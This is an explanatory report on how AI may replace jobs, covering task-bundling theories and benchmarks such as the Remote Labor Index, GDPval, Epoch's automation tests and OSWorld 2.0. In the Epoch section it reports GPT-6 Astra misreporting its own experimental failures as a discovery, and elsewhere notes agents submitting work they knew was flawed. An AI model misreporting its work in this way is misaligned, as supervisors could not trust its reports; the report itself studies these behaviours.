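| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
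|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations. Separately, occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink. Their study is the best evidence for any of these theories because it covers four decades and most of the labour market. It doesn't fully settle why the number of accounting clerks declined, because their model assumes a demand elasticity above 1, and they accept that employers may already have had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

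Partial automation could raise or lower pay in customer support. The theory predicts fewer, better-paid representatives if AI handles password resets and leaves complicated disputes to people. If AI instead supplies the product knowledge and a person delivers the answer kindly, the theory predicts more representatives on lower pay. The second outcome is plausible, at least for tools that assist a person on each call, because AI was found to help the least experienced support staff most.

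The model is less useful for understanding how a job ends. In the model, once machines do all the expert tasks, employment rises at first, pay falls to the level of work that anyone can do, and the occupation then shrinks slowly. It never disappears, because Autor and Thompson assume that every occupation keeps some untrained work that machines can't do, such as greeting customers. That assumption was reasonable for the computers they studied, but whether a fully digital job has any such work is disputed.

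### Weak and strong bundles

All of these theories assume that certain tasks belong together. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) ask how much it costs to separate them. Their model has two tasks, and AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone while a person does the other. In a weak bundle, separating the tasks costs little, so AI takes over one task and the worker's job narrows to the other. Employment or earnings then fall if demand is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, where separation costs more, AI makes the worker better at the job, but the worker still sells the whole service and keeps a larger share of the revenue.

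Luis Garicano's *The task is not the job*, published in his newsletter Silicon Continent, gives three reasons the tasks bundled into a job can be hard to separate. The firm may be unable to predict which tasks a customer will need. Doing one task may make a person better at another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. Or it may be hard to tell who was responsible when a joint result goes wrong.

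Unpredictability matters most for customer support. Wu visited a customer-service company in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. It still relied on people to notice what customers weren't saying and to head off exchanges that could end up on social media. A routine call can turn delicate at any moment, and a senior manager said that separating the two kinds would require "frequent switches between the AI and human modes" and cost too much. This is one manager's opinion, retold by an economist whose theory it supports, but a list of tasks would miss this switching cost.

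Travel agents show what happens when some of the tasks bundled into a job can be split off. Online booking took over searching and ticketing, and employment of travel agents is now more than 60 percent below its dot-com peak. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano attributes the rise to the remaining agents moving into luxury travel and charging for planning. Some of the rise may have come from the lowest-paid agents leaving, which also raises the average.

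Bundles can weaken over time. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of his July talk, describes unbundling as the real threat to workers. If coordination gets easier, AI does more of the tasks and leaves people only the "shells" of jobs, which pay badly because many others could do them. At the Hangzhou firm, an AI that could pass a representative a complete and accurate history of each case would make coordination easier, even if it got no better at calming an angry customer.

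### Can firms just split the job?

If firms can redraw jobs, they don't have to wait for AI to learn every task in a job before cutting the position. They can automate the tasks AI can do and give the others to other workers. Serôdio expects roughly this kind of adjustment in the near term, with firms moving the harder tasks into new roles and having people supervise the rest.

Often a firm can shrink the team and give each remaining representative more customers, without splitting the job. This works even when the job is a strong bundle, because the remaining representatives still handle their cases from beginning to end.

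Splitting goes further, because it can bring employment in an occupation to zero. The firm might send billing disputes to the accounts department and angry callers to team leaders, and then employ no representatives, even though AI still can't do either task. But whoever takes over a case has to work out what has already happened. With *r* still at 0.2, if AI does 30 percent of the job, an extra 21 minutes of catching up for each hour of remaining work would cancel the saving. If AI does 90 percent, it would take more than seven extra hours for each remaining hour. Handover time can therefore protect a job while AI does a modest part of it, but is much less likely to once AI does 90 percent. Strong bundles probably protect workers mainly by keeping AI from doing that much of the job, as in Hangzhou, where the firm couldn't separate the routine calls in advance.

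*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models how firms choose which tasks to combine into one job. Automation tends to split a job when the machine has standard interfaces that anyone can work with, and tends to widen it when running the machine takes the worker's own knowledge of the case. When a senior job's tasks are hard to separate, automation can also leave that job intact while eliminating a junior one. For example, an accountant who used to hand reconciliations to a clerk might have AI do them and check the results herself because she knows the client, so the clerk's job disappears. That would fit the drop in hiring of young Americans into jobs exposed to AI, though the payroll records can't show whether this is the cause.

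Companies are already cutting staff without having automated whole jobs, if their own explanations are right. The payments company Block announced in February 2026 that it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000, saying that AI tools meant it needed fewer people, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). Block may have had other reasons, but it still employs thousands of people, so AI had not taken over all of its staff's work.

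The objection is therefore right about layoffs. Headcount can fall a long way, and a job title can even vanish, years before AI could do the whole job. But the last task still affects whether jobs can return. As long as the work takes some human time, higher demand can create jobs again, either at the support desk or wherever the firm sent the remaining tasks, whereas work that takes no human time would only need more computing. Job titles don't show which situation a firm is in, so one would have to count the hours that people anywhere in the firm still spend on the work, including the team leader's calls with angry customers.

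## How well AI completes whole pieces of digital work

The hours people still spend on a job depend partly on how far their firm has adopted AI. To find out what AI could do if a firm let it try, researchers give it a whole piece of work and check whether a client or employer could use the result. Most AI tests instead cover isolated skills, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* notes that such tests offer limited insight into automation. Five recent efforts come closer to real jobs, and their results range from failure on every task to parity with professionals.

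| Test | Source of the work | What the AI receives | Who judges | Pass mark | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | The brief and the client's files | Trained evaluators and subject experts | A reasonable client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the professional's work | 15.8% of projects (mid-2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks written by professionals | Self-contained instructions | Industry experts | As good as a professional's work | Parity (by February 2026) |
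| One researcher's own tasks | Three tasks from his job at Epoch AI | Instructions and source material | The researcher | He would use the result | None of three (February 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from Epoch AI's work | About what a new hire would get | Epoch AI | Every item on a list of requirements | 65% of items (October 2026) |
| OpenAI's internal figures | Research tasks that staff gave to agents | The live task | OpenAI, by its own estimate | Finished without help | 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours (October 2026) |

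In all five, someone had already chosen and described the work, so even a perfect score would not show that AI can fill the job.

### Freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects well enough that a paying client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the test with Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. The latest scores come from the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

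To collect projects for *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. The freelancers were experienced, with an average of 89 earlier jobs on the site. The researchers discarded more than half of the 550 projects collected this way, then added a few dozen that they had commissioned or found elsewhere online, for a total of 240.

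Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished product. The AI gets the brief and the files. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Another supplied only a voice recording and wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company to go with it. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

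Evaluators open both the AI's version and the professional's, then score the AI's from 1 to 3. A 1 means a reasonable client would not accept it as the commissioned work. A 2 means it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version, and a 3 means it is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3. Mazeika and colleagues had tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

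The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly every project failed at first. Two people who each passed 2.5 percent of projects at random would still agree on about 95 percent of them.

| System | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
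| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The best agent in October 2025, when the test came out, also scored 2.5 percent, so the top score rose about sixfold in roughly eight months. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent, but the difference is less than one project. Sampling error matters more, because if the 240 projects were a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true rate would probably be between 12 and 21 percent, and the best 2025 agent's between 1 and 5 percent. The increase is therefore too big to be luck. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which may well do better.

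Better models account for only part of the rise, because the Center also changed the scaffold. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. The Center now runs each model in its developer's own coding agent and adds a tool for clicking and typing in ordinary programs. The agent works on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including programs for 3D modelling, video editing and music. It has up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when the work needs one.

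The Center also added an AI critic. Agents tend to overrate their own work, so a separate agent reviews each product as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it until the critic approves it or the money runs out. The Center says this improves results in practice.

Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 gives a better idea of the model's own contribution, since both ran in the new scaffold. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but Fable 5 costs more per token, and the Center chose the budgets so that few projects would hit the limit. Most of the doubling between the two probably comes from the model. The comparison with 2025 shows the model's contribution much less clearly. An employer wouldn't care, since it could buy the better scaffold along with the model, but some of these improvements happen only once, which matters when projecting the trend forward.

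At these success rates, AI isn't clearly cheaper than a freelancer. If every project used Fable 5's full $150 budget, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with the professionals' average of $633. The actual cost is lower because most projects finish under budget, and a client could save more by giving AI only the kinds of work it does well. But someone also has to check the results, since only one in six is good enough.

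Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure of savings called autoflation, which is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set of projects if each one goes to the cheapest supplier, human or AI, that can complete it. They count a failed AI attempt as infinitely expensive, so the project goes back to the human at the original price. Autoflation is an upper limit on what a client would save because it leaves out the money spent on failed attempts and the time spent finding them.

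### What the projects leave out

The projects cover only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so 15.8 percent is not the share of all remote work that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves interacting with people, work whose results take time to appear (such as raising a website's search ranking) and work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser (such as programming the back end of a website or app, which users don't see).

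These exclusions affect the score in both directions. AI is good at programming, so including more of it would probably have raised the score. But the rule about human interaction removes almost everything a customer-support representative does. The remaining projects include a lot of design, animation, audio and architecture, which a bookkeeper might never need to produce.

The pass mark is also high, because the AI's work is compared with a finished product that a specialist supplied. Another freelancer given the same brief would probably fall short of it some of the time. An employer replacing a worker needs the AI only to match the person who would otherwise have the job. Even so, many of the AI's attempts fall far short. The Center shows Fable 5's attempts at the ring, the advertisement and an architectural project, and judges that no client would accept any of them as finished work.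 The ring looked much better than earlier models' versions, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.

### Automated judges overstate the newest models

Having people inspect hundreds of 3D models and videos is slow and expensive, so the Center tried to automate the judging. It built an agent that opens both products in the relevant programs, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center set the agent's threshold so that the agent's pass rate for four earlier systems combined matched the human evaluators' 3.3 percent. It then used the same threshold for two newer models.

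| Model | Pass rate from human evaluators | Pass rate from the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge overstated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by 2.3. It scored both higher than people later scored Fable 5. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match), so it is useful for comparing two models but not for estimating how often a client would accept the work.

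The Center thinks the judge fails because judging is itself skilled computer work. In the architectural project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the 3D model would see the problem immediately, but an agent that can't reliably operate 3D software may look only at the picture.

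The AI critic may have made this worse. If an agent revises its work until an AI reviewer finds no more faults, the remaining faults will tend to be ones that AI reviewers miss. This is only a guess, but it would help explain why a judge that matched people's judgments of earlier systems became inaccurate as soon as it was used on new ones.

Automated grading seems to work better on GDPval, though the Center notes that OpenAI's grader still agrees with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other. OpenAI says the grader can't fully replace the experts.

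Employers face the same difficulty as the researchers. If AI can't reliably tell good work from bad, people have to keep checking the work, which limits the savings from partial automation. Checking could also take longer if the failures become more convincing.

### Longer projects were no harder

The Center grouped the projects by how long the professional had taken and found that the AI's success rate was flat or rose slightly with length. It therefore decided not to summarise the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. It accepts, however, that longer tasks are harder for AI in some fields, such as coding.

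AI still cannot do some tasks that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a fast-moving game. But current models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding tasks that would take a person hours.

This result is uncertain because GPT-5.5 passed only 15 projects. Dividing them by length leaves a handful in each group, so a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed. The long projects may also involve different kinds of work from the short ones, so longer projects might still be harder within a single kind, such as animation.

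But the finding is evidence against the idea that AI will take over a job's duties in order of length, starting with the five-minute ones. At a support desk, for example, AI might become able to analyse three months of complaints before it can handle a two-minute call from an upset customer. If so, even a job made up entirely of short duties could still include one that AI can't do.

### Parity on one test and 2.5 percent on another

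AI does far better on GDPval. Hundreds of experts helped OpenAI build the benchmark's 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours each on average. Epoch AI estimates that the experts' working time alone would have cost about $700,000. GPT-5.2 reached parity with human experts, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 probably did even better.

GPT-5.2 is also the model that passed 2.5 percent of the Remote Labor Index. Progress between the two tests therefore can't explain the gap.

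The main reason is probably that the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. These mostly use text, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index has many more projects that require using specialised software and noticing whether the result looks or sounds right.

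The size of the finished product probably matters too. A freelance commission often has several parts, and a client may reject all of it because of one bad part, as in the O-ring theory. The ring project, for example, needed an accurate 3D model as well as good pictures.

Length seems less important. The freelance projects take longer, but length is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two tests if longer projects within the Remote Labor Index don't have lower success rates. Missing information isn't a good explanation either, because Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each brief and its files contained everything needed to finish the project.

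The word "parity" can also mislead, because it describes an average over many tasks. If experts prefer the AI's work on half the tasks and the professional's on the other half, the two are at parity, but some of the AI's work in that second half may be unusable. An employer can more easily tolerate a worker who is slightly worse than a colleague at everything than one who does excellent work but sometimes sends customers false information.

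GDPval's content is closer than the Remote Labor Index's to the work of bookkeepers and support representatives, who spend their days on text and records. GDPval is therefore good evidence that AI can do many of the separate tasks in ordinary office jobs. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence on whether AI can complete a whole commissioned project. If it included more office work, its automation rate would probably be higher than 15.8 percent, but how much higher is unknown.

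Epoch AI's more general criticism of tests like GDPval is that researchers favor tasks that are cleaner than real work and have clear endings, because they want to run the tests quickly and often.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, raise a different objection. They think fields shouldn't be chosen by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few of them and many tasks already aren't worth the price of the best models. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, law and finance, and leaves out others such as government and real estate. That selection makes sense for comparing the most advanced models, but GDPval's broader coverage is more useful for estimating how many kinds of office worker AI could replace.

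### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Another approach is to give AI one's own work instead of standard tests. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, did this in February 2026 for the newsletter forecasts described earlier. He chose tasks he expected to be fairly difficult for AI, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and counted a result as a success only if he would use it himself.

| Task | What the AI produced | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
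|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article about data he supplied | A readable draft with so many small errors that he would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The main text on one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

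Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback on the article, with about forty comments in total, as his colleagues would for him. The model added the missing graphs and links, but other problems appeared.

Ho expected AI to master the website before the article, even though he thought the website would take a person several days and publishing the article is dull work that takes about two hours. The agents that tried to publish the article struggled with copying and pasting, and at one point the cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers. Human working time was also a poor guide to what AI could do in the Remote Labor Index.

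Ho expects AI to do large parts of his present work at some point between 2027 and 2029, but he doesn't expect his job to end then. He expects his work to shift, as with the podcast questions. He would then spend several more years managing AI systems, working around their odd weaknesses and doing the work that is hardest to explain to them. He warns that people who reduce a job to one activity and forecast when AI will be able to do it will usually pick too early a date, because they often can't identify the next bottleneck until they reach it.

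These are one person's guesses about one unusual job, and Ho says more skilled users might have got better results from the same systems. But the shifting bottleneck is a problem for every test described here, because workers take on other work when their tasks disappear, and a test's list of tasks is fixed.

### The same standard as an employee

Epoch AI expanded Ho's experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports, which use the standards it applies to its own staff. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new hire would receive. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

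Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), and on average their work met 65 percent of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count every task as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. They would hand over a task completely only if the AI's work met 100 percent of the requirements.

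An AI can score 65 percent and still be far from doing the work alone. Suppose a task has ten requirements and the AI has a 65 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all ten only about 1 percent of the time. To finish half of such tasks, it would need a 93 percent chance on each requirement. Real requirements aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the AI mostly met the easier ones.

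When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. A supervisor who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it. Fable 5.1 made a simpler mistake in a design task, where it put far too much into one chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style.

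The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. This helps explain why they can be useful to a programmer with a clear plan but unable to replace the person who made the plan.

Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed chart-making from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it in daily work. Removing tasks that AI has mastered keeps the test difficult, but the average score could then stay near 65 percent for years while AI takes over more and more of Epoch's work. The number of tasks removed would be a better measure of progress.

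The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two new models and four others, and again none met the standard for employees. The two new models were then the highest-ranked on Epoch's index of general AI capability, so a model can lead the field in general ability and still not be good enough for this office.

The Epoch test is closer to employment than the freelance projects are, because the AI has to find what it needs in an organisation's files and learn the organisation's preferences. It is harder than a real job in one way, because the models had a single attempt, whereas a new employee could ask questions and get comments on a first draft. It is much easier in other ways, because nobody changes the assignment halfway through and the work ends when the model hands it in.

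The test is also small, with only eleven tasks from one research organisation. Its results are weak evidence about payroll or customer service, where the work is more routine and an employer may accept a lower standard. The people who wrote the requirements also have a stake in whether AI can do their jobs, though it isn't obvious which way that would bias them.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

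*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks for its staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate was 46 percent in October, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

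These are live tasks, so nobody had to simplify them for grading. But the researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and they presumably held back many of the tasks they expected an agent to get wrong. The 46 percent therefore probably overstates the share of all two-to-four-hour tasks that the agents could do. The results may also understate progress since March, because people tend to give better agents harder assignments. OpenAI also sells the models behind these agents, so it has a commercial interest in good results.

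The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, but researchers who use agents this much must find them valuable. They still choose the assignments and have to rescue, redo or abandon more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they hand over.

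## What a worker does that a task test leaves out

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over to an AI agent, decide which systems it may access, and remember a month later how the last attempt went wrong. An AI that replaced a whole worker would have to do all of this too, and researchers have measured some of these abilities much better than others.

### Improving over months of feedback

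A new support representative may start out slow and become the best on the team within six months, because colleagues correct her mistakes and she remembers the corrections. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in June 2025 that language models can't improve this way. He had tried them on short language tasks from his own work and rated them five out of ten. For him, the deeper problem was that "there's no way to give a model high level feedback" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*). Rewriting the instructions helped, but not the way months of practice help a person.

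Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Most of a language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set during training, which ordinary use doesn't change. Information from its current work is held in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and is lost afterwards unless the scaffold saves it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle, while Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence to the contrary.

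In a 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gives the best reply to his own argument. Employers often say that new staff aren't worth their cost for the first six months. If a model could hold six months of work in its context window, it might not need to change its weights.

Models have improved a lot at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 96.3 percent on a test of retrieving specific items from texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8 percent. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 240,000 tokens a week, a million tokens is about four weeks of thought. Written memory extends that span. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can keep notes when its context window fills up and search what came before, whereas earlier models condensed everything into a summary and could lose details such as why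 a fix had failed.

Astra also learns quickly within a session. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar environments and counts how many actions it needs to solve them. Astra scored 99.9 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that once a frontier model understands how an environment works, it generally acts about as efficiently as a person.

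Keeping months of work in context is harder, partly because of the memory required. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, stores 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. Six months at Aschenbrenner's rate is about 6.2 million tokens, so this model would need roughly two terabytes for one worker. That is expensive but not absurd, and newer designs use less. But the rate covers only thoughts in words. Patel puts an hour of video at about a million tokens, so six months of recordings of the worker's screen would come to about a billion.

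Something therefore has to choose what to keep, and Patel thinks much of learning consists of making that choice. People forget most of the details and keep a few good intuitions. He doubts that notes can do the same, and compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner write down what went wrong for the next beginner to read. The comparison seems too harsh for a lot of office work. Much of what a representative learns in six months is which department handles what and which policies have unwritten exceptions, and notes can record that well enough.

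The other option is to put the lessons into the weights, but training needs far more examples than one worker's experience supplies. The code editor Cursor trains its autocomplete on what users do, but it has more than 400 million requests a day to learn from, all giving the same kind of feedback, which is whether people accept a suggested edit. Patel is more hopeful about on-policy self-distillation. The model at the end of a long session, with the whole session in its context, acts as the teacher, and the developer trains the original model, which lacks that context, to make the same predictions. Nobody has to grade the work, and the model gets a correction for every token instead of a single mark at the end. He imagines an AI that works with someone for a week, gets a thumbs up and has the week's lessons trained in, perhaps by the end of 2027. He gives no results for anything close to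 this proposal.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also notes that AI developers pay other companies to build training exercises for particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this would make little sense if the developers were close to an AI that learned like a person. The point is fair but not strong, since a developer might still find it cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it separately.

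The dispute is hard to settle because the usual tests weren't designed for it. Epoch AI's single-attempt tests, for example, don't measure whether a model would do better after six months of corrections. A direct test would keep one system in one job, correct it as a manager would, and compare its errors in the sixth month with those in the first week.

### Operating ordinary programs

Computer use is much better measured. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, up from about two minutes in the original OSWorld. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, filling in an old web portal, matching receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and finding the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim.

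Tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints an agent passes, while full completion requires passing all of them. Epoch AI charts full completion, which is closer to what an employer needs, because a claim with one wrong account code is sent back. The table combines the creators' own runs with later results compiled by Steel.dev.

| System | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran it |
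|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | The test's creators |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The test's creators |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI, which helped build the test |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks and covers only the tasks that work without internet access, and the times come from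 a simulation. Astra probably fully completed well under half of the tasks, since an agent from the company Simular with a partial-credit score of 73.0 percent fully completed only 28 percent.

Scores have risen since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports partial scores on OSWorld 2.1, a later version, of 89.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and 83.5 percent for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scores 79.5 percent on that version, about seven points more than OpenAI reported on the older one, so comparing scores across versions would overstate progress. Anthropic's comparison doesn't include full-completion rates, but it lists Fable 5.2 at 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, up from 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1, which suggests that recent gains extend to finished work.

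Cost is falling too. Claude Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computing per task, or about $350 for each task it fully completed. Simular's agent cost $15.70 per task, or about $56 per completed one. A US support representative on the median wage would earn about $34 for 1.6 hours of work, though many of the tasks need more specialised skills, which command higher wages.

Computer use has lagged behind coding, even though it is usually easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. Patel thinks this is because agents can't easily practise it at scale. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a programming exercise, but Amazon would block a thousand bots trying the same checkout. Developers can build copies of popular websites instead, and this gets cheaper as AI gets better at programming. If he is right, computer use should improve quickly, as it seems to have done during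 2026.

The remaining failures don't closely match how hard the tasks are for people. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11 percent were easy for agents. In one task, a pop-up advertisement moves around a booking page, and the close button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Because of this mismatch between human and agent difficulty, XLANG Lab thinks trends in time horizon, which researchers have measured mainly on software tasks, apply only partly to computer use.

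GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still did worse on longer tasks, fully completing 20 to 24 percent of those shorter than 45 minutes but none longer than 163 minutes. The Remote Labor Index found no such decline with length. One possible explanation is that a freelance project may be long because drawing is slow for a person, whereas a long OSWorld task has more steps that depend on earlier ones.

### How small errors add up

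If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is *pⁿ*. An agent with 98 percent success per step finishes a 50-step job about 36 percent of the time, and one with 99.9 percent finishes it about 95 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task on OSWorld 2.0, and an agent with 98 percent success per step would almost certainly fail a task that long.

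People also make mistakes at every stage of a long job, but they notice many of them and go back to fix them. Let *d* be the share of an agent's errors that it notices and repairs. Each step then leaves a lasting error with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and the chance of finishing becomes [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]ⁿ. In the table, *p* stays at 98 percent.

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Chance of finishing 318 steps |
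|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 61% | 4% |
| 90% | 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 99% | 99% | 94% |

Repairing 95 percent of errors has the same effect as cutting the error rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, so an agent that is only fairly accurate can be dependable if it checks its work well. But the formula applies only if every error can be undone, and a representative who sends a refund to the wrong customer may not get it back. Checking also fails when whatever caused the agent to make an error also keeps it from noticing the error.

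In XLANG Lab's tests, agents spent less than 7 percent of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them, even though they failed most tasks. Sometimes an agent noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway. GPT-5.5 completed about as many tasks with a limit of 150 steps as with 500.

The assumption that errors are independent is too pessimistic. If Fable 5.1 had an independent 77.9 percent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would fully complete about one task in a thousand. It actually completed 41.7 percent, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. This concentration helps a firm automate part of a job, because the firm can learn which tasks to hand over, but it helps much less with replacing the worker.

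Newer models may be better at checking their work. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 verifies its own work and flags results that don't reproduce. In OpenAI's internal test, the rate of misleading claims about what the model can do fell from 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The most important measure here is the share of its own mistakes that an agent finds and fixes, which neither Anthropic's description nor OpenAI's test provides.

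### Unstated context, priorities and colleagues

Some errors happen because the agent starts work without being told what it needs to know. On *OSWorld 2.0*, agents did worst where they had to work out facts missing from the instructions, keep track of many items, or notice that something had changed. In a purchasing task, a message in the team chat overrides an earlier rule, and a later message changes the budget and supplier rules. Agents tended to stick to their existing plan. In another task, the weaker agents submitted a visa application without the required financial evidence, though they could have asked the user for it.

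Asking good questions includes judging when to ask, because an assistant that asks about everything saves little time. OpenAI reports that Astra fills in routine gaps itself, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and can continue other work while it waits. OpenAI also says Astra handles new instructions better than earlier models, which sometimes treated a comment as a new goal and dropped the original request. It gives examples of this but no success rate.

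There is little independent evidence. Only six of the 108 OSWorld tasks test whether an agent asks the user for help, and only ten change while the agent is working. The "user" is another language model with a fixed set of facts, so it always knows what it is supposed to know. A real client may not know the answer, or may give a different one a few days later.

Setting priorities is harder still to measure, because a test normally supplies the goal. A representative with thirty open cases and an hour left has to decide whom to call back. If she chooses badly, the firm may find out only when a customer cancels two months later. The skill is also hard to train, for the reason Patel gives for slow progress on computer use, and this kind of work is much harder to copy for practice. A developer can copy a website but can't rerun the same quarter with the same customers a thousand times to see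 which decision caused the result. AI companies are betting that skills learned on repeatable exercises will carry over to work like this. Patel regards that as an open question, and the published scores don't show whether they will.

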